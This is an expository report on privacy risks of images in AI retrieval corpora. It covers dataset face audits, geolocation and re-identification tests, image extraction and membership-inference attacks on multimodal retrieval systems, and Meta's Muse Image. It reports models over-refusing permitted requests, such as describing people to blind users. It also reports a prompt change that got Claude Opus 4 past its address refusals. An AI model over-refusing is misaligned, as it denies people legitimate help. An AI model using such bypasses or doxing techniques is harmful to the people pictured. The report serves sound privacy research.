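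However, if the 100,000 images all came from addresses that still worked in 2025, the figure of 109 million would describe CommonPool as it was in 2023, when every address worked. A fresh download would contain closer to 86 million such images, because about a fifth of the addresses no longer return pictures.

The figure is also less serious than it sounds, because most of the missed faces covered less than 400 square pixels, or 20 by 20 pixels. A stranger would struggle to recognise anyone from a face that small, but the team also found many clear, high-quality faces.

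Small faces can still pose a privacy risk when other information appears nearby. Among the 854 images, 155 came with a location in the caption or picture, 52 came with a name, and 48 clearly showed a child under 13. Some were screenshots in which a tiny profile picture appeared next to the person's full name. Scaled up in the same way, the 52 images with names correspond to about 6.7 million across CommonPool. This estimate is much rougher than the 109 million because it rests on so few cases, but it is probably a better guide to the risk.

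### Earlier audits and what followed

Before the CommonPool audit, *Large Datasets* (Prabhu and Birhane, 2020) examined the best-known part of ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Only three of the categories are kinds of people, but automatic face analysis found people in 83,436 images. A guided search of categories including swimwear and underwear also found about 60 images that were pornographic or taken without the subject's consent.

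They also criticised Tiny Images, a set of 79 million pictures whose creators had reported that 23% contained people. Tiny Images used slurs as category names, and its curators withdrew it after the press covered an early version of the paper.

In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021), who included members of the ImageNet team, ran Rekognition over the images and paid online workers to correct the results. They found 562,626 faces in 243,198 images, or 17% of the images in the dataset. That is nearly three times as many images with faces as Prabhu and Birhane had found, in a set only slightly larger. An audit's method can evidently change its count a great deal, which is a reason for caution about all such totals. Yang and colleagues released the face locations so that others could blur the faces.

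Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, looked for individual children in LAION-5B, which overlaps substantially with CommonPool. Its first investigation (Human Rights Watch, 2024) described 170 photographs of Brazilian children. One shows a two-year-old touching her newborn sister's fingers, and the caption and metadata give both girls' names and the hospital's exact location. *Australia* (Human Rights Watch, 2024), the second investigation, added 190 photographs, including one whose caption gives the full names and ages of two small boys and the name of their preschool.

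These cases show how much a single entry can disclose, but not how common such entries are. Human Rights Watch reviewed less than 0.0001% of LAION-5B, or fewer than 5,850 images. Its reviewers were presumably searching for children, and the results of a targeted search can't be scaled up to the whole dataset. Scaling up the 190 photographs of Australian children they found would give about 190 million, an implausible number for a country of under 30 million people.

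LAION, the German nonprofit behind the dataset, had already withdrawn it in December 2023, after a Stanford researcher found links to suspected child sexual abuse material, and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, the following August. LAION (2024) reported receiving 399 links from Human Rights Watch and removing every one that matched, but said it could confirm private information in only some of them. Part of this disagreement may be about definitions, because people differ on whether a photograph of a recognisable child with no name attached is a privacy problem. Human Rights Watch's *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* (2024) confirmed the removal, and noted that it would not undo the training of models on the earlier version.

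Between January and March 2026, Australia's online safety regulator received more than 100 reports of anonymous accounts misusing pictures from schools' websites and social media, according to Human Rights Watch's *Australia School Photos Scraped for AI-Fueled Image Misuse* (2026). Much of the material was AI-generated, and some of it was sexual. Because the reports describe people taking pictures from the schools' own pages, they are stronger evidence that such photographs attract abuse than that datasets are to blame.

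### From billions of images to a few thousand

Two recent papers on retrieval touch on personal information in images, but neither measures how much of it a corpus contains. According to *Walking the Embedding Space*, some of the web images in its general-purpose test corpus show identifiable people. *Identity-Decoupled Anonymization for Visual Evidence in Multi-modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) proposes a way to alter faces in retrieved pictures and assumes that any of these pictures may contain a face.

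The simplest way to fill the gap is to apply CommonPool's rates to a smaller collection. The estimates below are for 5,000 images drawn from the web in the same way.

| Finding in the CommonPool sample | Rate | Expected in 5,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Rekognition found at least one face | about 19% | 950 |
| SCRFD missed every face, and a person confirmed one | 0.85% | 43 |
| Precise coordinates in the Exif metadata | 0.29% | 14 or 15 |
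| Résumé matched to a real person | 0.0013% | 0.07 |

On these figures, a small corpus would contain hundreds of faces and a handful of precise locations, but would have only about a 1 in 16 chance of containing a résumé that someone could match to its owner.

However, retrieval curators search by subject, and the subject can matter more than anything else. The best evidence comes from ImageNet, whose creators found candidate images by sending category names to image search engines, much as a curator would. Yang and colleagues found that the share of images with a face ranged from 0.1% for the rock beauty, a tropical fish, to 97.5% for bridegrooms. Among broader groups, it was 1.7% for birds, 1.8% for insects, 35% for wheeled vehicles, 48% for musical instruments and 59% for clothing.

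A curator can use these rates to make a rough forecast before downloading anything. If $n_s$ is the number of pictures planned on subject $s$, and $p_s$ is the share of pictures on that subject with a face, then

$$\text{expected images with a face}=\sum_s n_s\,p_s$$

At ImageNet's rates, a corpus of 2,000 vehicle images, 2,000 bird images and 1,000 musical instrument images would have about 1,216 images with faces (706 + 34 + 476). A corpus of 5,000 bird images would have about 85. ImageNet's pictures are well over a decade old and people checked each one for relevance, so a new search might give different shares, but bird images would probably still contain faces much less often than clothing images.

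The effect is even larger for documents. Résumés that the team could match to a person made up 0.0013% of the whole CommonPool sample but 4.6% of the images whose text contained résumé terms (168 of 3,634), a rate about 3,500 times as high. Those images were selected by the words inside them, so the rate among a search engine's results for "résumé" could be higher or lower. Still, a corpus whose topics include bank statements and job offer letters, like the one for the MemLens test, probably contains far more real documents than the table suggests.

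Collecting images through a search engine also changes which people appear in them. Many of the photographs of children in LAION-5B did not seem to be findable through an online search, according to Human Rights Watch, and one came from a YouTube video that its creator had kept out of the site's search results. A curator who relies on a search engine would probably miss most pictures like these. The pictures that a search does return are more likely to come from news sites and popular blogs, which tend to name the people they show.

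Two practices in building retrieval corpora probably make the privacy risks greater than in CommonPool. Curators often set a minimum image size, which should leave fewer of the tiny, unrecognisable faces that made up most of CommonPool's missed faces. Some also keep the text around a picture, whereas CommonPool kept only the alt-text. Only 52 of the 854 CommonPool images with missed faces came with a name, and that share would very likely be higher if each entry included the surrounding text.

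The evidence above comes from other collections, and a curator with a few thousand images can learn more by inspecting them directly. Checking a random sample is enough to estimate how often something common appears, such as faces, but it is a weak test for anything rare. If a curator finds no identity documents in 300 random images, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, because at that rate the chance of finding none is $0.99^{300}$, or about 0.05. In a corpus of 5,000 images, a 1% rate would mean 50 documents. Checking all 5,000 at five seconds each would take about seven hours.

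## How a photograph is linked to a named person

Most of the faces that blurring missed in the CommonPool audit had no name beside them, but someone could still name the people by matching the picture, the face or the place to information stored elsewhere.

### Names stored with the picture

The most direct way to link a photograph to a name is through the text beside it. Suppose the travel blog had captioned its photograph "Our neighbour Anna Berg on market day". The corpus would then hold the woman's name and face in one entry, so nobody would have to recognise her. The text identifies her only if it names her and makes clear which person she is. A caption may list six names under a picture of eight people, or the only name on the page may be the photographer's.

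Multimodal models can accurately link pictures of famous people to their names. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), a study of sexualised AI images of real people on the social network X, used the model Qwen3.5 to read whole conversations, text and pictures together, and name any targets who were public figures. The names were correct in 84.9% of cases. The researchers didn't ask for the names of private individuals, so the result is weak evidence of how well models can identify them.

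Many web photographs come with a username, which can also be a starting point for identifying someone. *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Aufschläger, Folz and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which AI agents linked pseudonymous accounts on the forum Hacker News to LinkedIn profiles. At best, the agents found 55% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches they reported were correct. The experiment used only text.

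Text in the picture, such as a name badge or a parcel label, can also supply the name, but only if it is legible and belongs to the person pictured. A plumber's name on a van, for example, doesn't identify a woman walking past it. *MultiPriv* (Sun, Li et al., 2025) tested more than 50 multimodal models on privacy tasks, including copying private details from images. GPT-5 copied the details exactly in 48% of the English tasks and 54% of the Chinese ones.

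Exif metadata sometimes includes the camera owner's name, as the CommonPool audit found. The name is unavailable if a website removes the metadata on upload. The owner is usually the photographer, so the name may not belong to anyone in the picture.

### Finding the same picture or the same face elsewhere

Reverse image search compares whole pictures, so it works best when another page carries the same photograph. If a blog posts a photograph of a woman by a clock tower, and the town's newsletter has printed the same photograph with her name, a search could lead from the blog's copy to her name. If no other page carries the photograph, the search will probably return other pictures of clock towers. It would be unlikely to find a photograph of the same woman on a beach, because the two pictures have little else in common.

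A face recognition service compares faces instead. It locates the face in a photograph, turns it into an embedding and looks for similar embeddings among the faces it has collected. Developers train the encoder that produces the embeddings on many pictures of the same people, so that two pictures of one person get similar embeddings even if the lighting or hairstyle differs. The service typically returns pages with similar faces, and the name again comes from the text on those pages. The service could find the woman in the market square through an unrelated picture, such as her portrait on an employer's website.

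To link a photograph to a name, a face-search service needs a face clear enough to compare and another picture of the same person with a name nearby. Large collections also produce false matches. If a hypothetical system wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million, comparing one face with 100 million others will produce about 100 wrong matches ($10^8\times10^{-6}$). Because of such errors, a match alone does not establish who someone is.

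A journalist at Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, judged that dedicated face recognition tools typically identify people most accurately. The journalist was reluctant to use them because of their murky ownership and privacy practices. Some laws also restrict the databases these tools use.

General multimodal models can sometimes name a face without searching, presumably because their training data included many captioned pictures of that person. This is much more likely to work for a film star than for a passer-by. The answers can also be inconsistent. In *Contrastive Privacy* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro named different people when researchers repeated a question about the same obscured picture. It once gave the names Nigel Farage and Tucker Carlson for a picture that included Leonardo DiCaprio. A wrong name can also cause harm, by linking someone to a scene they were never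 in.

### Working from the surroundings

If neither the text nor the face identifies the person, the background may still reveal where the photograph was taken, because buildings, plants, road markings and street furniture vary from place to place. According to *Not Where You Think* (2026), reasoning models break a problem into steps, compare hypotheses and refine the answer as evidence accumulates. With web search, they can also use outside information.

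*Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents DoxBench, the most detailed test of this. The team took 500 photographs in six areas of California with iPhones, which recorded the true coordinates. Some were taken at private homes, and some were selfies of team members. The team then asked 13 models for the address and gave the same task to 268 people, recruited online, who had little experience of locating photographs. A smaller set of 50 scenes came from Google Street View.

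| Photographs | Who answered | Median error | Within 564 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Non-expert people | 37.22 km | 6.0% |
| California | GPT-4o | 0.40 km | 6.0% |
| California | o3 | 5.46 km | 14.7% |
| California | GPT-5 | 4.35 km | 17.4% |
| Street View | o3 | 6.42 km | 16% |
| Street View | o3 with web search | 1.09 km | 34% |

The median errors can mislead because they cover only the photographs for which a person or model gave a usable address. Luo and colleagues also removed outliers from the models' results before calculating the medians. GPT-4o has the smallest error in the table, but it answered only 13% of the time, probably on the easier photographs. The last column is a better guide for the California set because it counts unanswered photographs as failures. Its cut-off of 564 metres (1,850 feet) comes from California's legal definition of precise geolocation. By that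 measure, o3 succeeded about two and a half times as often as the people did.

Luo and colleagues also combine accuracy and willingness to answer in a score they call GLARE:

$$\text{GLARE}=H(R)+V\log_2\frac{A_0}{\pi\,d_{50}\,\bar d}$$

Here $V$ is the share of photographs answered, $A_0$ is the land area of the Earth, and $d_{50}$ and $\bar d$ are the median and mean errors. $H(R)$ is the information, at most one bit, in whether the model answers. Each extra bit roughly halves the area left to search. On the California set, o3 scored 16.3 bits and the people scored 13.1, without the paper's scaling factor of 100. Knowing only that a photograph comes from California provides about 8.5 bits, so a good part of every score reflects the easy step of recognising the state.

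On Street View scenes, web search reduced o3's error from 6.42 km to 1.09 km, but this improvement was measured on only 50 pictures, all of which Google had already published with their locations. Aufschläger and colleagues also report an error of 5.46 km just before the 1.09 km figure. The two figures come from different photographs, so the difference between them can't be attributed to tools alone.

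Luo and colleagues also gave o3 tools and had it retry a sample of California photographs on which it had failed. The median error fell from 64 km to 27 km. Some improvement was likely even without the tools, since the team had picked photographs on which the first attempt went badly.

Linking a location to a named person requires another clue, such as a house number and a record of who lives there. The number of people living within a distance $r$ of a point is roughly the population density times $\pi r^2$. In a city with 5,000 people per square kilometre, about 470,000 people live within 5.46 km of a point, 19,000 within 1.09 km, and 5,000 within 564 metres. On a country road, there might be only one household within 564 metres. The models' success rate within 564 metres was also about 11 percentage points lower at private homes than in public places.

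All these models date from 2025 or earlier. *VeilLens* (Jin, Li and Sun, 2026) reports a newer test on 500 dashcam images from 18 European cities. Gemini 3.1 Pro located 40.2% of them to within half a kilometre, and GPT-5.2 located 11.4%. Among Google's smaller models, the share rose from 15.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 41.6% for its successor, Gemini 3 Flash. However, the images come from Cityscapes, a well-known public dataset, so the models may have seen some of them in training. Dashcams also record streets, which are probably easier to place than a back garden.

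Journalists' tests have given less consistent results. The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025) summarises a trial by the investigative group Bellingcat, in which 20 models tried to identify where 25 travel photographs were taken. A few ChatGPT models slightly outperformed Google Lens, a reverse image search tool, and the rest did worse. In a later trial of 24 models published by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, Google AI Mode did best and GPT-5 did considerably worse than earlier OpenAI models. Yet GPT-5 was slightly better than o3 on DoxBench. The tests used different photographs and scoring, so a model's rank on one is a poor guide to its rank on another.

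The surroundings in a photograph can reveal private attributes as well as a location. Aufschläger and colleagues cite earlier work in which models inferred such attributes with up to 76.4% accuracy from pictures with no people in them. Each guess narrows the list of people a picture could be about, although it doesn't identify anyone by itself.

### How retrieval brings scattered pictures together

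Suppose a travel blog shows a woman in front of a tower in a market square, and a local newspaper also photographed her there, with a caption that names several shoppers. On the open web, a reader of the blog would probably never see the newspaper's picture. In a retrieval corpus, the two pictures have similar embeddings because they show the same tower, so one question about the tower can retrieve both. The model then receives both pictures of the woman and a name from the newspaper's caption, although nobody searched for her.

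Ordinary image embeddings match places better than people. Because CLIP encodes the whole picture, two photographs of the square have similar embeddings, while photographs of the woman in two different towns may have very different ones. A system that stored a separate embedding for each face would match the photographs of the woman too. DeepImageSearch did something similar when it grouped faces across personal albums to build its test.

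Sun and colleagues tested whether models can link a photograph to a person when given the information needed to do so. They invented 40 people and made ten images and a written description for each, linking names, faces and identity numbers to details such as health and home address. In separate tasks, the models had to decide whether different images showed the same person, identify which person a known detail belonged to, and follow a chain of steps, such as from a face to a location to an identity.

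Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 89% of the English re-identification tasks correctly, and 96% of those that linked text with a picture. The open model Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking scored 90% and 96%. Model size made little difference. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL did almost as well overall as the 32-billion one (87.1% against 87.4%). This matters for privacy because people can run small open models on their own machines, where no company can monitor their use.

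These scores probably overstate what would happen in a real corpus. Sun and colleagues built the connections into the material they gave the models, whereas a retriever would have to find the right pictures among many of other people. They left retrieval from outside databases for future work. No one seems to have published a measurement of how often a search of a real retrieval corpus returns a person's name and an unnamed picture of them together.

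### Models that decline to identify people

Some developers train their models not to name people in pictures. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) used Grok 4.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Llama 4 Maverick in a test on naming ten public figures, but left out Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4 because both refuse to identify people in images. The privacy risk of a corpus could therefore depend on which model its operator connects to it.

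Chatbots are similarly split on requests for home addresses. EPIC, a US privacy organisation, found that Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Meta AI declined to give one out, at least at first. Press reports described Grok as willing to do so.

A single model can also be inconsistent. In Sun and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 refused about 45% of the tasks that involved linking information to a person. At its default setting, it refused 56% of the Chinese tasks and 43% of the English ones. Refusals rose from 30% to 68% when the researchers switched from low to high reasoning effort. When GPT-5 did answer, it was right 91% of the time. This suggests that its low overall score (46%) was mostly due to refusals rather than a lack of ability, although it may have refused the harder tasks more often.

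Refusals can also depend on how someone asks. On DoxBench, Claude Opus 4 without extended reasoning gave a usable address for only 24% of the photographs. After Luo and colleagues changed the prompt, it gave one for 94% of the photographs it had previously left unanswered. The earlier refusals therefore offered little protection, although most of the new answers were imprecise, with a median error of 21 km.

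Training a model to name public figures but not private people is difficult, because the model would often have to recognise someone to know which they are. People also find this distinction hard. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, annotators sorted the people targeted into categories such as politician, content creator and private individual. Their agreement was 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.91 for perceived gender. Refusing to name anyone avoids this problem but also blocks legitimate uses.

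That study is an example, since finding out which public figures people were targeting required names. The Indicator journalist wanted to recognise people in videos and ran more than 100 tests to see whether general AI tools could replace face recognition services. If the tools refuse, a journalist with a deadline may go back to face recognition services. Refusals can even make it harder for people to sort their own photographs. In *MMPB* (2025), a test of personalised assistants, GPT-4o avoided saying whether a person in a labelled reference photo appeared in another picture.

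Refusals may do the most harm to blind people who use a model to describe their surroundings. They may want to know that a woman with a shopping bag is coming towards them, and a model can tell them this without naming her. Yet some models have refused even to describe people. In *VISTA* (2026), the older open models Qwen2-VL and Phi-3.5-Vision refused between 35% and 65% of questions about people, depending on the model and the ethnic group pictured. Both refused most often when the people pictured were Asian. The other four models never refused more than 2.2%, so a high refusal rate is avoidable. The test didn't involve blind users, and some of the refused questions may have called for judgements based on appearance.

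One reason models refuse too often may be that they assume the user means harm. Deng, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?*, gave a small Qwen model existing notes on what users might intend, some of which contained unsupported guesses about harmful motives. The share of answers that opened with a refusal rose from 12.9% to 45.0%. With notes based only on the visible evidence, it was 12.1%. The questions covered safety in general, but the same problem could arise when someone asks who is in a photograph.

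Refusing to identify faces also doesn't remove names that are already in the corpus. A model that refuses may still repeat a caption that names the person, and a system that shows its sources may display the caption even if the model doesn't repeat it.

### Harm to people pictured

People were tracing others through photographs before these models existed. In 2019, *The Times* reported that a stalker had found the Japanese singer Ena Matsuoka through a reflection in her eyes. Luo and colleagues tested the models on 46 photographs whose clues were mainly in reflections. On average, the models placed only 3.5% of these within 564 metres of the correct location.

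The best official evidence of recent harm comes from Australia. On 28 July 2026, the country's online safety regulator, eSafety, issued an advisory on misused school photographs, Human Rights Watch reported. Early that year, eSafety had received reports of anonymous accounts posting AI-generated dance videos, face swaps, memes and invented stories about teachers and principals, mostly on TikTok and Instagram.

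Almost all the reports involved images taken from schools' own websites and accounts, not from a retrieval corpus, and they are not evidence that an AI system identified anyone. eSafety notes that the people behind the reported accounts are often believed to be current or former students, who would already know their teachers' names. In eSafety's *School photo posts vulnerable to emerging AI threat*, the commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, also refers to a significant number of recent cases of sexual deepfakes made in schools.

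The reports are still relevant to retrieval because they show what people do with a face once they can connect it to a name and a school. The advisory warns that a uniform can identify the school, a caption can name the student, and location tags or public timetables can reveal where someone is likely to be. A corpus that stores a school photograph with its page text could keep all these details together.

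Victims may also have trouble getting the results taken down. The regulator, eSafety, can order the removal of sexual deepfakes, but a face swap or a fake dance video may not meet the legal threshold for removal, especially if the target is an adult, however much distress it causes.

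## How a system's answers can reveal stored images

A system's answers can disclose a stored photograph in three ways. The system can show the picture or a link to its page, as its designers intended. The model can describe the picture or draw a copy of it, even if the operator never meant users to see the original. Or the answers can reveal only that a particular picture is in the collection, which researchers call membership inference.

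Intended display needs little testing because the operator can foresee it. A system that illustrates its answers with pictures from its corpus will show the woman with the shopping bag to people who ask about the clock tower. The other two ways of revealing images are harder to foresee, and researchers have measured them on test systems.

### Describing and redrawing retrieved pictures

Zhang and colleagues built test systems on three collections: 10,539 web images from the Conceptual Captions dataset, 1,539 handwriting samples, and 79,789 medical images. In 500 queries to each system, they asked the model to reproduce the one picture retrieved for that query. They tested two image-generating models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Lumina-mGPT.

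The 500 queries to the web collection retrieved only 105 different pictures, because many queries retrieved the same ones. By one measure, Gemini produced near-copies of 65 of these, or 62% of the pictures retrieved but only 0.6% of the collection. Retrieved pictures therefore had little protection, and most of the collection stayed hidden because no query retrieved it. More queries would presumably have retrieved more pictures.

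The counts depend heavily on how one defines a near-copy. The table gives the number of different pictures copied, according to three measures.

| Collection | Pictures retrieved | Model | MSE | PSNR | SIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web images | 105 | Gemini | 65 | 48 | 61 |
| Web images | 105 | Lumina | 88 | 35 | 39 |
| Handwriting | 75 | Gemini | 69 | 63 | 73 |
| Handwriting | 75 | Lumina | 75 | 72 | 75 |
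| Medical images | 101 | Gemini | 81 | 46 | 77 |
| Medical images | 101 | Lumina | 73 | 41 | 49 |

Mean squared error (MSE) compares two pictures pixel by pixel, and peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the same error on a logarithmic scale:

$$\text{MSE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-y_i)^2,\qquad \text{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the values of pixel $i$ in the original and the copy, from 0 to 255. Zhang and colleagues counted a copy if the MSE was below 90, a typical difference of about 9.5 levels per pixel. They separately counted copies with a PSNR above 30, which is equivalent to an MSE below about 65. The PSNR test is therefore stricter, and its count is lower in every row.

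SIFT finds distinctive points in each picture, such as corners, and checks how many of them match. A copy shifted a few pixels to the left can fail the MSE test but pass this one, because the corners still match. A blurry copy with the right colours can do the opposite.

Lumina's results on the web images are puzzling. Counting repeats, 386 of its outputs passed the MSE test and 166 passed the PSNR test. If the team calculated both from the same pixels, 220 outputs must have had an MSE between 65 and 90, which is a narrow range for so many. The team may have prepared the images differently for the two tests. Gemini's counts are closer together, and based on them it appears to have copied between 46% and 62% of the web images it received.

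None of the three measures checks whether a face in the copy is recognisable. Suppose the woman's face fills 0.5% of the clock-tower photograph, and the model draws a different face whose pixels are typically 60 levels off. This adds only $0.005\times 60^2=18$ to the MSE, so the picture could still count as a near-copy without showing her. Another picture could show her face perfectly but fail the test because the sky is the wrong shade. Measuring the risk to people in the background would require comparing the faces separately.

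Models that produce only text can also disclose pictures. Zhang and colleagues had another model score, out of 100, how well each description matched the picture's caption. Gemini's descriptions scored above 80 for 73 of the 105 web pictures, compared with 57 for Qwen2.5-VL and 55 for LLaVA, which are both open models. A description can match a caption such as "a clock tower on market day" without identifying anybody. The handwriting results are more worrying, because Gemini repeated over 80% of the words in each of the 75 samples it retrieved. A system whose corpus includes a bank statement or a prescription could disclose the document's contents in the same way.

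These figures come from deliberate attempts to extract pictures. The systems produced far fewer copies when the queries didn't explicitly ask for them. Retrieving up to four pictures per query did little to increase copying, because the models tended to pick one picture or merge several. Many real systems retrieve several pictures at once, so they may produce fewer clean copies than the test systems did.

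### Testing whether a picture is in the collection

In a membership test, the tester already has a picture and wants to know whether the system has it too. In *Do Multimodal RAG Systems Leak Data?*, Al-Lawati and Wang (2026) gave test systems a picture and asked whether it matched any of the retrieved ones. They used four collections, including web images from Conceptual Captions and pictures from MRAG-Bench, and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Half of the test pictures were in the collection, so guessing would be right half the time.

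On the web images, the models answered correctly 95% to 99% of the time. The retriever almost always found the picture if it was there, which is unsurprising because an exact copy has the same embedding. Al-Lawati and Wang summarise their results with the F1 score, which combines precision $P$, the share of "yes" answers that are right, with recall $R$, the share of stored pictures that get a "yes":

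$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The scores ranged from 0.89 to 0.99 across the models and collections. Precision was lowest, at 0.82, when the model InternVL3.5 answered questions about the MRAG-Bench pictures, many of which show the same object. A "yes" for the clock-tower photograph might likewise mean that the system has another tourist's picture of the tower.

Curators may crop or otherwise alter pictures before storing them, so Al-Lawati and Wang repeated the test on the web images with altered copies of them in the collection. They tried cropping the pictures to 60% of their original size, turning them grey, blurring them, covering a small patch, adding noise, and rotating or flipping them. The average F1 score fell to between 0.96 and 0.60, depending on the change, and rotation reduced it most.

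The score of 0.60 for rotated pictures is hard to interpret. Answering "yes" every time would score 0.67, because half of the test pictures were stored. But if precision stayed close to 1, the test still found about 43% of the stored pictures, and a "yes" would be strong evidence that a picture was stored. Al-Lawati and Wang suggest rotation as a possible defence, though it would stop working once testers knew about it.

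*ImageAuditor* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the harder problem of systems that accept only text. The tester can't upload the picture, so the tool writes queries meant to retrieve it and compares the system's output with the picture. With four queries per picture, a stored picture scored higher than an absent one more than 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At a cut-off that wrongly flagged 5% of absent pictures, the tool detected about half of the stored ones. The tester normally needs access to the system's embedding model, although the tool also worked with a substitute.

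The ImageAuditor team also analysed why such tests fail. Let $\rho$ be the chance that a query retrieves the picture if it is stored. Let $h$ be the chance that the output passes the cut-off when the system has retrieved the picture, and $f$ the chance that it passes otherwise. For a single query,

$$\text{detection rate}=\rho h+(1-\rho)f,\qquad \text{false alarm rate}=f$$

The difference between the two rates is $\rho(h-f)$. If the system rarely retrieves a picture, $\rho$ is small and the test can barely detect whether the picture is stored, even if the model would copy it faithfully once retrieved.

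A positive result also means less when few of the pictures tested are in the collection. If $\pi$ is the share that are, then

$$\Pr(\text{stored}\mid\text{positive})=\frac{\pi\cdot\text{detection rate}}{\pi\cdot\text{detection rate}+(1-\pi)\cdot\text{false alarm rate}}$$

ImageAuditor detects 50% of stored images and wrongly flags 5% of images that are not stored. A positive result is therefore right 91% of the time if half of the tested pictures are stored, but only 9% of the time if one in a hundred is. When someone checks their holiday photographs against a corpus of a few thousand images, the share stored is probably closer to one in a hundred, or even lower.

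Operators have some ways to make membership tests harder. Al-Lawati and Wang found that the tests' success fell substantially when the system placed the user's picture before the retrieved ones in the model's input, but they didn't measure whether this also made ordinary answers worse. Instructing the model to refuse questions about the retrieved material failed in preliminary tests. They also tried screening each request with a separate model, but none of the five they tested, including GPT-5.2, recognised the membership question as an attempt to extract information, which is understandable because it is normal to ask whether two pictures are the same.

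### When the pictures were already public

Most of these studies concern private collections. Al-Lawati and Wang give the example of a patient's scan in a hospital system, where a "yes" could reveal that the patient was treated there. But anyone can already find the woman's photograph by searching for the tower, so a model's imperfect copy adds almost nothing. Confirming that a landmark corpus contains a picture of a landmark also reveals little.

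The answer changes if the original is no longer online. If the blog's editor removed the picture at the woman's request, a corpus that had kept a copy could still show, describe or redraw it. Many of CommonPool's web addresses no longer work, though nobody knows how many of those pictures were removed for privacy reasons.

A corpus can also disclose more than the public page did if the curator has added labels. Al-Lawati and Wang tested whether someone with a picture could get the system to reveal the picture's stored caption. For web images in the collection, the best model returned the exact caption 83.5% of the time and the worst 47%. The rates were lower for medical images, at 38% to 45%, partly because the system also retrieved similar scans and their captions. Success on medical images also fell as the collection grew to 10,000 images.

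Someone who has an unlabelled snapshot of the woman could learn her name if the curator had stored it in the caption. For a public photograph, this is probably a more serious risk than the membership test. The experiment doesn't show a name being revealed, because the creators of Conceptual Captions had replaced names with general words such as "actor". An operator can avoid the problem by leaving names out of captions that don't need them.

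Knowing that a photograph is in a corpus can reveal something private about the person in it. Suppose a charity builds a corpus from photographs of its addiction support meetings, some of them copied from members' public pages. An employer with a picture of a job applicant could test whether the corpus contains it. A match would suggest that the applicant had attended a meeting, even if the employer would never have found the page where the picture first appeared. A match in a corpus of clock tower photographs would be harmless, so a curator needs to consider what the collection's subject implies about the people in it.

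Membership tests can also help the people pictured. The ImageAuditor team says copyright holders and regulators could use its tool to audit collections, which are often scraped from the web with little record of where the pictures came from. Al-Lawati and Wang add that an image's owner could retrieve the caption to check whether it was wrong or harmful. A person who posted a self-portrait could use a positive result to support a deletion request.

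Such a test would be less useful to the woman in the market square, because she would need a copy of a photograph she may not know about. A negative result wouldn't prove much either, since ImageAuditor missed about half of the stored pictures at the 5% cut-off. If the system accepts images, she would also have to send her picture to the operator to test it. And a screening model that learned to block membership questions would block her along with the employer. An operator who wants to help people find their pictures could do better by searching the index for them and requiring some proof that the person asking is the one pictured.

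### Meta's Muse Image

On 7 July 2026 Meta launched Muse Image, an image generator in its chatbot, Meta AI, that was designed to make new pictures from other people's photographs. Users could mention a public Instagram account and generate pictures of its owner. Instagram's *New Effects in Stories from Meta AI* (2026) suggested making birthday cards and memes about group trips. According to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026), users could do this with any adult's public account unless the owner had opted out, and owners weren't told when someone generated pictures of them.

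Privacy groups and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA objected. Meta replied that the tool had protections against violent, sexual or defamatory pictures of real people. It withdrew the feature on 10 July but kept the rest of Muse Image in service. Meta's *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) now carries a notice that the feature "missed the mark" and is "no longer available".

The evidence suggests that Meta AI retrieved the photographs when a user asked for a picture. Thurrott's *Meta's New AI Image Generator Can Use Public Instagram Photos* quotes the company's original explanation that "tagging a username lets Meta AI use public photos to build a visual". Veiga's *Amid criticism, Meta reins in new AI tool* (2026) reports that the tool could use photographs from public accounts as a reference when creating new images. According to TechSpot's *Meta's new AI tool can generate images of you* (2026), opting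 out stopped people from making new pictures from an account's photographs. This also suggests retrieval, because a company can't remove photographs from a trained model by changing a setting.

Meta hasn't published how the system found and selected the photographs. Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (2026) explains that the model can search the web for visual references and combine people, objects and clothing from several input pictures, but doesn't cover tagged accounts. The user supplied a username, so the system may have looked up the account directly without comparing embeddings. *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026), by the law firm CMS, describes the concerns as being about training on public content. Training is a separate use of the photographs, and withdrawing the tagging feature would not undo it.

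Critics of Muse Image objected to what people could now make with photographs that were already public. The tool was working as designed, and nobody had to trick it into revealing a hidden picture. In the Washington Examiner's *Privacy advocates fret over Meta image tool that works on public accounts* (2026), Thorin Klosowski, an analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called this "a new use of the photos" and argued that users should have to opt in. Measuring how closely an output matches a stored picture would not detect this harm, because a convincing picture of someone in a place they have never been may not closely match any of their photographs.

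TechSpot reported that opting out didn't delete pictures people had already generated. The setting covered only an account's own posts, so someone who appeared in a friend's public photographs would have had to ask the friend to opt out.

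## Data protection law and consent

Suppose a university laboratory in the EU is building a benchmark for questions about landmarks. The team runs a few hundred image searches, downloads the results and publishes the pictures so that others can test their systems. One picture, from a travel blog, shows a clock tower and a woman with a shopping bag. Anyone who knows the woman could recognise her, and nobody has asked for her consent.

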